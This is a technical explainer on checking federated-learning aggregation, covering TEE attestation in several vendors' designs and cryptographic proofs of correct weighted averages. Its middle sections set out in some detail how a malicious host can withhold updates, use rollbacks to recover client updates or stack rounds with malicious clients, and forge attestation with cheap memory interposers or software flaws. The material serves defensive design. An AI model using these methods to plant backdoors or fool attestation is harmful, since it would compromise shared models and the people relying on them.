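### Settings and code that the measurement may leave out

A matching measurement does not always cover the aggregation library. On AMD SEV-SNP, the default measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware but not its kernel (the core of the operating system), according to NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*. An optional setting adds the kernel, its start-up instructions and a small set of files it loads first. Even with this setting, the measurement does not cover the application on the disk.

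A system can close this gap by having each layer measure the next. In Google's design, the hardware measures a small piece of firmware, which starts a chain of measurements through the kernel to the application. The firmware is short enough for one expert to review in full, and outsiders can rebuild it and compare the result.

NVIDIA uses disk encryption. A small program called InitApp is among the first files that the kernel loads, so its hash is part of the measurement. InitApp sends the hardware's evidence to a separate key service, which releases the disk key only if the measurement is correct. The server's operator does not have the key, so they cannot usefully edit the library on the encrypted disk.

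This protects the library after someone has built the disk, but a client cannot use it to find out what the builder put there. NVIDIA's design assumes complete trust in the person who builds the virtual machine and in the computer they use. The hospitals therefore need to review or reproduce the disk's contents and also check the measurement at start-up.

Settings need the same attention as code, because a measurement of the code alone stays the same when an administrator shortens the waiting time to exclude hospital B. NVIDIA's design keeps site-specific settings, including NVFlare's signed startup kits, on an unencrypted drive that the host can change. The kits' signatures help only if measured code checks them before using the files, and they do not protect other settings on the drive.

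Meta's system handles settings more directly. Srinivas and colleagues put a hash of the public start-up parameters in the quote, so each phone can check them along with the code. A hospital could use the same method to check how the aggregator weights updates, how long it waits for slow clients, how many replies it needs and what threshold its filter uses.

Code that the server loads after the measurement can defeat the check. Many frameworks let an operator supply a custom aggregation rule when a job starts. If the approved program accepts any such rule, a verifier can learn little from the measurement about how the program will combine the updates. NVFlare blocks custom code in its confidential mode, and the operator has to include all application code in the image beforehand.

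A model checkpoint is also an input that can contain a backdoor. Google has proposed a form of training in which phones upload encrypted data and TEEs on the server calculate the updates. In that design, the operator can supply the initial model weights after attestation, so someone could start the approved program with a backdoored model. To prevent this, the clients would need an approved hash of the starting checkpoint, and the measured code would have to reject any checkpoint that doesn't match it.

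### Google's confidential federated computations

Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel have described ways to attest federated aggregation. The methods differ in who checks the evidence and how much of the computation they protect.

| System | Who checks the attestation | Can outsiders inspect the server code? | Where the aggregation step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's confidential federated computations | The phone checks a key service, which checks the other TEEs | Yes, except for proprietary parts that the design permits | Inside TEEs |
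| Meta's PAPAYA | The phone | Not in a way they can verify, according to Google | Mostly outside the TEE |
| NVIDIA FLARE | A key service at start-up, then the server and clients | The source is public, but the base images come from NVIDIA | Inside the TEE |
| OpenFL with SGX | Intel's service, whose signed result participants can check | Yes, the framework's source is public | Inside the TEE |
| Flower | No advertised attestation of the aggregator | Yes, the framework's source is public | On whatever server the operator uses |

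In Google's system, a phone checks one TEE-hosted service, called the ledger, instead of every server that will handle its data. The ledger holds the decryption keys. The phone receives an access policy that lists the programs that may process its upload, their order, their privacy settings and how often each may run. It then encrypts its upload so that no one can change the policy afterwards.

For example, a policy might allow one program to select certain records and a second to add them up with a stated amount of privacy noise. Each may read the data once. Before releasing a key, the ledger attests the program requesting it and compares its code and settings with the policy. If an attacker has altered the summing program, its measurement no longer matches the policy, so the ledger withholds the key and the program cannot read the updates.

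Outsiders can inspect the server code in public repositories and rebuild the programs. Google also publishes its signatures on approved programs and policies in Rekor, a public transparency log. Phones can require proof that a signature is in the log, which lets anyone monitoring the log find every program and policy that those phones might accept. Without the log, a researcher would have to collect records from individual phones and could still miss a version sent only to other phones.

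Google itself signs the approvals for server code. Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system was not using this option when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025. If Google approved compromised code, phones would accept it, though outside reviewers might later find the problem.

The design proves how the system protects private data, but not that the global model is uncompromised. It allows proprietary code to change each user's data before the protected aggregation, because the limit on privacy loss holds whatever that code does. Such code could poison every update without breaking the privacy guarantee. The final TEE also releases its result to ordinary servers. Phones could detect a change made there only by checking that the model they download is the one the TEE released.

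Eichner and colleagues found in preliminary tests that TEEs slowed down data-heavy work much more than calculation-heavy work, mainly because of repeated copying between ordinary and protected memory. An aggregator that receives thousands of large updates does a lot of this copying. The slowdown may be acceptable on a smaller scale. *ExclaveFL* (2024), which describes a research prototype that also puts attestation reports in a transparency log, reported overheads of up to 9% on realistic models.

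### Meta's PAPAYA

Meta built PAPAYA to avoid most of that copying. In *Papaya* (2021), Huba, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that moving 20-megabyte updates from 1,000 clients into a TEE would take about 6.5 seconds, based on a measurement with one client. In PAPAYA, each client instead sends the TEE a random seed, usually 16 bytes long, so 1,000 clients send about 16 kilobytes in total.

The client expands its seed into a mask the same length as the model, adds the mask to its update and sends the masked update to the ordinary aggregator. The TEE uses the seeds to recreate the masks and adds them up. Once enough updates have arrived, the TEE gives the aggregator only the total of the masks, which the aggregator subtracts from the total of the masked updates.

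For the four hospitals, this could look as follows:

| Hospital | Contribution (samples × update) | Mask | Masked value sent to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| B | −30 | −8 | −38 |
| C | 120 | 31 | 151 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 210 |

The TEE reveals the 100, and the aggregator calculates 210 − 100 = 110. It then divides by 1,000 samples to get the correct average of +0.11.

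In PAPAYA, each phone checks the TEE and its settings before sending a seed. But the TEE never receives the updates or the new model. An ordinary aggregator outside the TEE subtracts the masks and creates the global model, so altered code there could add 0.05 without affecting the attestation. The TEE helps keep individual updates private, but it does not protect the model from a compromised aggregation library.

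Huba and colleagues tested the PAPAYA training system on nearly 100 million Android phones, so attestation by phones is at least compatible with a very large deployment. Eichner and colleagues write that outsiders cannot verify PAPAYA. They work for a competitor, but Huba is also an author of their paper.

Meta's later system runs the addition itself inside an SGX enclave, and Srinivas and colleagues also tested it on nearly 100 million Android devices. The phones check the enclave's code against a hash published for audit. Srinivas and colleagues say the code should ideally be fully open source. But they designed the system to collect statistics and consider it a poor fit for training models.

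### NVIDIA FLARE

FLARE can run the whole federated learning server, including the code that averages updates and produces the new model, inside a protected virtual machine. This protects more of the code an attacker could alter to insert a backdoor than PAPAYA does. NVIDIA still labels the feature a technical preview in *FLARE Confidential Federated AI*.

The key service makes the first check, when the virtual machine starts. After that, NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* has the participating sites check each other. To register, a client sends the server a token containing its attestation evidence. The server checks the token and replies with its own, which the client compares with its security policy. In NVIDIA's sample settings, tokens last 100 seconds and the sites repeat the checks every 120 seconds. If a site with confidential hardware fails a check, the whole system shuts down.

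Repeating the check confirms that a genuine protected machine is still responding, but does not measure its memory again. FLARE also skips sites without confidential computing enabled. A hospital should therefore require a valid token from the server, since the absence of an error might only mean that the check was skipped.

FLARE's source code is on GitHub, but NVIDIA supplies the virtual machine's base images and asks users to contact it for the build scripts. An outsider can therefore read the aggregation code more easily than reproduce the full image. Building an image takes about 1,000 seconds. If a server and four hospitals all use protected machines, building their five images one after another takes about 83 minutes.

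On Microsoft's Azure cloud, FLARE uses Microsoft's attestation service by default. NVIDIA's *Azure Confidential Virtual Machine Deployment Guide* gives the address of a shared instance of that service. The hospitals then rely on Microsoft both to operate the machine and to evaluate the evidence about it, unless they also check the hardware's signed evidence themselves.

### OpenFL and Flower

OpenFL can run its server and clients in SGX enclaves using Gramine. Parvanov and Shah, who work at Intel, propose a procedure for attesting these enclaves. Each participant's enclave produces a quote and sends it to Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service. The service compares the quote with the federation's policy, which can include approved hardware, firmware and code. If the quote matches, the service signs a token that any other participant can check with Intel's public certificate.

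This spares each hospital from interpreting quotes itself, but Intel both makes the processor and judges the evidence. Participants also have to share the tokens and check them regularly by hand. Parvanov and Shah suggest adding the attestation result to the certificates that OpenFL already uses for encrypted connections. A normal certificate shows which organisation runs a server. The extended version would also show what code the server is running, and the software could check both each time it connects.

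Flower Labs' *Flower SuperGrid* lists company logins, role-based permissions and audit logs as security features. These control who can use the system and record what they do, but a client cannot use them to verify the aggregation code. Flower Labs also offers a service called Confidential Remote Compute, but advertises it for running language models, not for combining updates. Hospitals that want an attested Flower aggregator would have to put it in a TEE and arrange the client checks themselves.

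## Attacks that remain against an attested aggregator

Hospital B can use a correct measurement to confirm which program started inside the TEE, but that program still depends on the rest of the machine, called the host, to deliver its messages and store its files. Someone who controls the host can therefore interfere with training while the approved code runs as written. In *DIST-FL*, Wu and colleagues studied two ways to do this. The host can withhold clients' updates, or it can restore an old saved state so that the program repeats a step. Other attacks break the hardware's protection, and some let a server with altered code pass attestation.

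### Withholding updates

Encryption stops the host from reading B's update or changing it unnoticed, but the host can still discard it. The approved code then acts as if B's connection had failed, averaging the other three updates and raising the weight by 0.20 instead of 0.11.

Four hospitals could prevent hospital B from being left out by requiring four replies in every round and including that setting in the attested measurement. A round without B would then fail. A system of phones can't require every reply, because some phones always drop out.

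Wu and colleagues measured the damage from blocked updates on CIFAR10 and on a dataset they call FEMNIST, which they describe as ten classes of fashion images, although the name normally refers to handwritten characters. They compared a server with one TEE to their own design, which uses several. In the first test, each round should have included 50 of 100 clients, but the host let through only 20 randomly chosen updates. In the second, the host knew which clients held a particular class of image, such as trucks, and blocked those clients. The accuracy figures for the second test cover only the blocked class.

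| Attack | Images | Accuracy with one TEE | Accuracy with DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 updates instead of 50 | CIFAR10 | 72% | 86.6% |
| 20 updates instead of 50 | FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| One class blocked | CIFAR10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| One class blocked | FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a model with 12.5% accuracy on trucks has learned almost nothing about them. If trucks make up a tenth of the test images and the other classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by only about 7 percentage points.

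The first test is harder to interpret. The researchers had spread the data randomly over the clients, so the 20 that got through should have represented the rest fairly well. The paper's standard CIFAR10 set-up uses only 25 clients per round and still reaches 86.6%, so it is unclear why 20 should do so much worse. The paper also reports accuracies of 86.6% and 82.4% for ordinary runs of 1,000 and 500 rounds, but describes the attack tests as lasting 30 rounds. These doubts matter less for the second test, where accuracy falls by over 66 points on both datasets.

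### Whether biased selection can plant a backdoor

A host that only withholds updates can skew the model, but it can't plant a backdoor unless a client sends a backdoored update. The same is true of altered code that only omits updates. Wu and colleagues measured lost accuracy and did not test for backdoors.

If some clients are malicious, the host can increase their influence by withholding honest updates from the aggregator. Suppose 50 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round and five of them send the same backdoored update. Those five normally make up 10% of the average, but if the host delivers them with only four honest updates, they make up 56%. Robust aggregation fails too, even though the filter inside the TEE runs correctly, because it needs an honest majority. The median of nine values, for example, is the attackers' value when five of the nine are theirs.

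An attested minimum number of replies limits how much the host can increase the weight of malicious updates by excluding honest ones. With a minimum of 30, the host has to let in at least 25 honest updates, which reduces the five malicious ones to 17% of the average. They still have more influence than they would in an honest round.

### Restoring an old state

A TEE loses its memory when it stops, so the program inside it regularly saves its state to the host's disk, encrypted so that the host can't read or edit it. In a rollback attack, the host keeps an earlier copy of the saved state, restarts the program and gives it the old copy. The old copy decrypts correctly, so the program can't detect that it had already moved past that state.

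If the approved code draws clients at random inside the TEE, the host can't choose them directly, but it can roll back the aggregator's state and make the code draw again. Suppose 1% of a large population of phones is malicious and each round uses 50 phones. About one draw in 73 contains three or more malicious phones. By repeating the draw until this happens, the host can get at least three malicious phones in every round.

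The host can also repeat the aggregation with one update missing and compare the two results. With all four hospitals, the average is +0.11. Without B, it is +0.20. B's update follows directly:

(1,000 × 0.11 − 700 × 0.20) / 300 = −0.1

Encrypting B's message then fails to protect B's update. Under FedAvg, the host needs only one rollback per client to recover the updates. Krum also leaks updates through rollbacks, though recovering all of them can take far more.

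Wu and colleagues point out that the two weaknesses, client exclusion and rollback, reinforce each other. A host that doesn't know which clients hold truck images can leave out ten of 50, see how the model's performance changes, then roll back and try a different ten, gradually learning which clients to exclude.

Wu and colleagues examined five earlier TEE designs and judged four of them, including Meta's PAPAYA, to be open to both biased selection and repeated aggregation. Google's confidential federated computations prevent repeated aggregation because the ledger tracks how often a program may use the data. But Wu and colleagues judged that they do not prevent the host from withholding updates.

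### A shared ledger and a proof of input

A hardware counter could number the saved states and so reveal an old one, but such counters are slow and wear out with use. DIST-FL instead spreads the record over several servers, each with its own TEE. It needs 2f + 1 servers to tolerate f dishonest ones, so five servers can tolerate two. A round works as follows:

1. The servers agree on a random number generated inside a TEE, and each derives the same list of clients from it.
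2. The clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. One server acts as leader for the round. It sends the others a bitmap, a list with one bit per client that shows which updates it has received.
4. The other servers send the leader any updates it lacks, together with a confirmation. The leader's TEE can't aggregate until f + 1 servers have confirmed.
5. The leader's TEE aggregates the updates and adds the result to an append-only ledger that the servers' TEEs keep together. The servers then take the new model from the ledger.

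Steps 3 and 4 are the proof of input. Since at most f servers are dishonest, at least one of the f + 1 servers is honest. If B's update reached that server, the leader has to include it. Waiting for all the servers would be stricter, but a single dishonest server could then halt training by not responding.

The ledger prevents rollback because it accepts one result per round. A host can still restart its TEE with an old file, but the other servers already hold the later entry.

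Wu and colleagues tested a prototype on 50 SGX cloud machines in three cities, with up to 3,400 clients. They compared it with a single TEE and with two heavier designs. One put every client update through the ledger, and the other used multi-party computation, in which several servers compute on encrypted or divided data without a TEE.

| Design | Training time | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|
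| Single TEE | 1,210 seconds | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | 2,350 seconds | 84% |
| All updates through the ledger | 2,480 seconds | 33% |
| Multi-party computation | 2,097 seconds | 39% |

The paper claims that DIST-FL matches a single TEE and has six times the throughput of its counterparts. DIST-FL matches the single TEE in accuracy but takes almost twice as long. The sixfold figure fits the comparison with the design that puts every update through the ledger. With a 13.1-megabyte model, a round took 142 seconds with that design, 14 times as long as with a single TEE, so DIST-FL, at about twice the single TEE's time, was about seven times faster. The same calculation gives about five times faster with a 0.9-megabyte model. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL on the smallest model but about four times slower at normal sizes.

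The prototype also tolerated server crashes. With nine servers, losing four had almost no visible effect, and losing the leader caused a pause of about a second. Training stopped when eight failed at once.

These guarantees depend on who runs the servers. If one company operates all five, or one administrator can log in to three of them, the assumption of an honest majority gives little protection. Four hospitals and a university could each run one instead. Wu and colleagues also suggest a faster variant in which the leader goes ahead without waiting for missing updates, but then B's update is no longer guaranteed to count.

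DIST-FL also assumes that nobody can read or change what happens inside an enclave, even on a dishonest server. The other servers accept the leader's result because it came from a TEE. An attacker who could break one server's TEE might therefore insert a false model whenever that server was the leader.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

Server processors encrypt the TEE's data in main memory, but the encryption has two weaknesses. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key is unchanged. The processor also can't verify that encrypted data is current, so it accepts an old value in place of a new one. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

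Researchers published two such attacks on older DDR4 memory in 2025. In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status, SecurityWeek reported. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media. Battering RAM uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. It affects both SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025).

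The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, the current type of memory, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), using mostly second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false SGX or TDX statements for a program running on any computer, even one without a TEE. They could also present another machine's NVIDIA GPU attestation as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

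The latest attack of this kind, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), uses an interposer built from $159 worth of parts. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and control of the host's software afterwards. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. In a federation, an attacker could use this to run an aggregator with a backdoored library, and the aggregator's quote would still carry the hospitals' approved hash and a valid signature.

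| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the host | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Out of scope for both companies |
| DDRop | One brief visit, plus control of the host | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Out of scope for both companies |

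Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for the two DDR4 attacks because it had never claimed that this encryption protects integrity against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for DDR5 and names the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer for DDRop, and adds that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

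No simple patch is available. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. It recommends a stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge a measurement with that mode on. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted attacks on repeated ciphertext, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

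### Attacks that need only control of the host

Software alone has defeated the protection on AMD's processors several times in 2026, which makes the vendors' position harder to accept. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host can interfere with the set-up of SEV-SNP and then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD responded with firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack through the same part of the processor, with the same consequences.

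*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan servers that extracts the secret a chip uses to derive its attestation key. The secret is fixed in the chip, so the owner can't replace it if it is stolen.

StackWarp differs in leaving attestation intact. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that a malicious host can use it to take over a program inside a protected virtual machine. A hospital would receive a genuine quote for the approved aggregation library while the running library did something else. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates for most of the affected processors in July and October 2025. Where integrity matters most, the researchers advise operators to consider disabling hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

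In a side-channel attack, the host watches which parts of memory a protected program uses, or how long it takes, and infers some of its data. For an aggregator, this is mainly a threat to privacy, unless the attacker recovers a key. In its *TDXRay* notice, which concerns research on Intel TDX, AMD treats the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises developers to write code that resists them.

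A hash of the public key in the quote also may not guarantee that B's update reaches the machine B checked. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Attestation identifies software, so a client that also needs to know which machine it has reached must check that separately.

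### What attestation is worth when the operator has physical access

An attestation quote from a server in the operator's own building is weak evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with it. Forging a quote takes skill, but the parts cost less than many office printers, and the published DDRop designs include the circuit boards and firmware. If hospital A runs the aggregator in its basement and the other participants worry that A might tamper with it, the TEE's attestation should not be enough to reassure them.

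An attestation quote protects better against people without physical access to the machine than against those who have it. It can reveal that an intruder has edited the aggregation library on disk, or that an administrator has installed the wrong version by mistake. This protection weakens if the intruder controls the host and the firmware is out of date, so the hospitals should also require the quote to show recent firmware.

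Hosting the server in a commercial data centre separates the administrator from the hardware. Hospital A could then manage the aggregator without being able to install an interposer, though the others would have to trust the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker might still get access.

The genuine server's location is not enough protection if clients accept a quote from any Intel processor. An attacker could extract a key from a second-hand server and use it to sign a quote for altered code running elsewhere. Intel advises clients to consider how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says platform owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the machines' certificates. The hospitals could accept only listed processors in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues report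 that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

With such a list, attestation depends on the word of the data centre's owner. A hospital that doesn't want to trust the owner or the processor's manufacturer needs evidence about the calculation itself, such as a cryptographic proof that the aggregator included the hospital's update and computed the average correctly.

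## Proving that a weighted average was computed correctly

A hospital can check an aggregator's arithmetic without trusting the machine it runs on. Either someone else repeats the sum, which requires seeing every hospital's update, or the hospitals publish sealed versions of their updates that anyone can add up without reading.

### Repeating the sum

Suppose the four hospitals appoint a university as their auditor. Each hospital sends its update and sample count to both the aggregator and the university. The university calculates (20 − 30 + 120 + 0) / 1,000 = +0.11 and compares this with the aggregator's result. If the aggregator returned +0.16, the university would notice the discrepancy.

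To check the average, the university has to get the updates directly from the hospitals, because an altered aggregator could forward false ones. It should also recompute the average with separately written software, since a second copy of a compromised library would repeat the same error. This software is easy to write because a weighted average takes only a few lines of code.

For phones, the amount of data is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 phones and 20-megabyte updates, the auditor would receive 20 gigabytes per round. It could instead check a random tenth of the rounds. If the aggregator altered 50 rounds, the auditor would then have a 99.5% chance of checking at least one altered round, but if it altered only one, the chance would be 10%. The auditor should always check the last round, because the aggregator can plant a backdoor in that round alone.

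### Rounding differences and the tolerance they require

Two uncompromised machines can get slightly different averages from the same updates. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep at least seven digits or so, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly. A server may add updates in the order they arrive, and a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts.

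The auditor has to accept small rounding differences. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, each addition introduces a relative error of at most about 0.00000006. For the four hospitals, the additions could shift the average by about 0.00000003. With a tolerance of 0.0000001, the auditor would accept an honest result and reject an added 0.05, which is 500,000 times the tolerance. A federation with more clients needs a wider tolerance because the worst-case error grows with the number of additions.

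Altered code could still make changes smaller than the tolerance. Over 10,000 rounds, a change of 0.0000001 per round adds up to at most 0.001, far less than the 0.05 in the example. But the code could change millions of weights this way at once, and the combined effect could be larger than expected from the size of each change.

Whole numbers avoid this problem because they add up to the same total in any order on any machine. Lesaignoux and colleagues multiply each value by a power of two and round it to a whole number before aggregation. The auditor can then require an exact match.

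Only the final division still needs rounding, and a check can allow just the nearest whole number. If S is the total, m the number of updates and z the reported average, Lesaignoux and colleagues require:

−m ≤ 2(m·z − S) ≤ m

With a total of 100 from three clients, z = 33 passes because 2 × (99 − 100) = −2. If the server reported 34, the value would fail because 2 × (102 − 100) = 4.

### Checking a sum without seeing the inputs

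Hospitals that can't share their updates can publish commitments to them instead. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. Lesaignoux and colleagues use a standard kind, the Pedersen commitment:

c = m·G + o·H

Here m is the hidden number and o is a random number called the opening. G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together, and m·G means m copies of G added together. A computer can calculate m·G quickly even if m has 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find how many copies of one such point add up to another.

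The random term o·H keeps m secret. Without it, an outsider could guess that hospital A's number was 20, calculate 20·G and check whether the result matched the hospital's commitment.

Commitments also add up. The sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers, and its opening is the sum of their openings:

(m₁·G + o₁·H) + (m₂·G + o₂·H) = (m₁ + m₂)·G + (o₁ + o₂)·H

Each of the four hospitals commits to its weighted update, which is its update multiplied by its number of samples. The openings are small here to keep the example readable.

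| Hospital | Weighted update (m) | Opening (o) | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 20·G + 12·H |
| B | −30 | 5 | −30·G + 5·H |
| C | 120 | 9 | 120·G + 9·H |
| D | 0 | 31 | 0·G + 31·H |
| Total | 110 | 57 | 110·G + 57·H |

Everyone else sees only a single point for each commitment, so they can't tell that D's number is zero. The server reports the total, 110, and the combined opening, 57. Each hospital adds up the four published points and checks that the result equals 110·G + 57·H.

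Suppose altered code reports 160, which would raise the weight to 0.66 instead of 0.61. The server then needs an opening o′ for which 160·G + o′·H equals the same point. That requires 50·G = (57 − o′)·H, so the server would have to find how many times H goes into 50·G, which is the calculation nobody can do in practice. The check therefore fails whatever opening the server sends.

This protection disappears if the server knows how G and H are related. The hospitals should therefore derive H from a public text by a fixed procedure, so that nobody can choose an H whose relation to G they know.

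The hospitals also need to commit to their sample counts. Otherwise, the server could report the correct total of 110 but claim that it came from 500 samples, which would double the step to +0.22. If the hospitals commit to 100, 300, 400 and 200, the server can open only a total of 1,000. Each hospital can then calculate 0.50 + 110/1,000 = 0.61 itself instead of accepting the server's model.

The server needs the combined opening. The hospitals can send it their updates and openings directly, in which case the commitments hide the updates from everyone except the server. They can also use secure aggregation to add up both the updates and the openings, so that the server learns only the totals, 110 and 57.

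### VerifyNet and VeriFL

A separate commitment for every weight takes a lot of space. On a typical curve each takes 32 bytes, while an ordinary weight takes 4. A linear homomorphic hash compresses the whole update into one point. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, which applies such a hash to removing a client's influence from a model, gives the formula in multiplication notation. In the notation used above, it reads:

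h = m₁·G₁ + m₂·G₂ + … + m_d·G_d

Each of the d model weights has its own public point. As with commitments, the sum of the clients' hashes is the hash of the summed updates. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) also shows how to combine the hashes when clients count differently in the average. If the sample counts are public, anyone can multiply each client's hash by its count (100 for A, 300 for B and so on) and add the results to get the hash of the weighted total.

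The hash has no random part, so an outsider could use it to test guesses about a client's update. Early schemes hid the hash in different ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced VerifyNet, which requires the server to send each client a proof along with the result and tolerates clients that drop out. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) explains that VerifyNet combines the hash with pseudorandom functions, which turn a secret key into random-looking numbers, and protects the updates with two layers of masks. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* lists slow verification and a large amount of extra data as VerifyNet's drawbacks.

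*VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reduces the amount of verification data by combining the hash with commitments. The data grows with the number of clients but not with the size of the model. A consortium that moved from a model with 100,000 weights to one with a million would send no more verification data, although each client would do more calculation. The method therefore suits four hospitals training a large model better than it suits thousands of phones.

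Qin and colleagues describe a later version, LightVeriFL, that saves work by checking several rounds together. But if clients check ten rounds at a time, they could train on a false model for up to nine more rounds before they find out.

### zkFL

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders can check the sum without learning the updates or the total. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, designed such a system against a server that drops, replaces or invents updates:

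1. Each client makes a Pedersen commitment to every weight in its update and signs the commitments.
2. The client sends the server its update, its openings, the commitments and the signature.
3. The server adds up the updates and combines the commitments.
4. The server creates a proof that each commitment matches the update behind it, that the total is the sum of those updates, and that the named clients made the signatures.
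5. The clients check the proof before they start the next round.

The server still sees every update, because Wang and colleagues leave the clients' privacy from the server to later work.

The protocol as described also does not tie the proof to the model. The server sends clients the total, a commitment to it, and the proof, but not the combined opening, so a client can't check that the total it received is the one inside the commitment. A server could prove that the sum is 110 and send 160. Sending the opening would fix this. Hospitals that hold all the commitments could then check the total directly, as in the worked example, and would need the zero-knowledge proof only to convince outsiders.

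Wang and colleagues tested zkFL with up to 32 clients on image and text models. It did not affect the models' accuracy or the number of training rounds they needed, but it was slow. For ResNet50, an image model with 23.5 million weights, the server took about 55 minutes per round to generate the proof, and checking the proof took about half as long. Clients also took 10 to 20 minutes to make the commitments for the smaller ResNet18 and 25 to 45 minutes for ResNet34. Generating the proofs alone for 1,000 rounds with ResNet50 would take about 38 days.

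For ResNet50, Wang and colleagues estimate that a client transfers 1,474 megabytes per round, two-thirds of it commitments. They calculate that this takes 12 seconds at one gigabit per second. At 20 megabits per second, a more realistic speed for a phone, it would take almost ten minutes. The estimate is rough, because a table in the same paper lists the commitments at half that size.

### Newer schemes and published breaks

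Recent schemes are much faster, but they often depend on stronger assumptions. The scheme in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses two servers run by organisations that do not collude. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real values. It uploads the first part to one server, and the other server generates the second part from a key it shares with the client, so neither server can read the update alone.

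The check uses secret multipliers that every client knows but neither server does. Suppose the multiplier for the hospitals' weight is 7. Each hospital multiplies its value by 7 to get a tag, and the four tags, 140, −210, 840 and 0, add up to 770. The clients get the total from the first server and the combined tag from the second, then check that 7 × 110 = 770. A false total of 160 would give 1,120 and fail the check. For a whole model, each client multiplies every weight by that weight's multiplier and adds up the products, so the tag is still one 8-byte number. A server that has to guess has less than one chance in a billion billion of passing.

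The next table compares these results with those for zkFL and two other schemes. RVFL uses two servers and several helper machines, while OPSA relies on a TEE. The time is how long one client spends preparing and checking the evidence in a round.

| Scheme | Clients | Weights | Client's time | Extra data for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | Up to 32 | 23.5 million | About 27 minutes, plus making the commitments | About 982 MB (estimate) |
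| RVFL | 1,000 | 80,000 | 210 seconds | 640 KB |
| OPSA | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.26 seconds | 152 bytes |
| Dual-server tags | 1,000 | 80,000 | 0.07 seconds | 8 bytes |

The models differ greatly in size, so time per weight is a fairer comparison. By that measure, dual-server tags are about 80 times faster than zkFL, even without counting the time zkFL clients spend on commitments. The lead over OPSA is less certain because OPSA's figures come from its developers' tests on different hardware. The dual-server scheme also uploads 8 bytes per weight, twice the size of an ordinary 32-bit weight.

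This method is fast but has a weakness, because every client holds the same multipliers. A server that obtained them from one client could look for a false total that has the correct tag. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* excludes collusion between a server and a client from its guarantee. If hospital A ran one of the servers and also took part as a client, it would have the multipliers, and the other three hospitals could not rely on the tags. Pedersen commitments don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on a secret that the clients share.

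Another gap in the basic version is that the tag does not cover the number of participants, which clients get from the first server and divide the total by. A version for weighted averages treats each client's weight as one more value in that client's update, so the tag also covers the total of the weights.

The clients can check the starting model. If training starts from random weights, each of the two servers sends a random seed, and every client generates the same initial model from both seeds, so neither server can slip in a model with a backdoor. If training starts from a public model, the clients have to trust its publisher instead.

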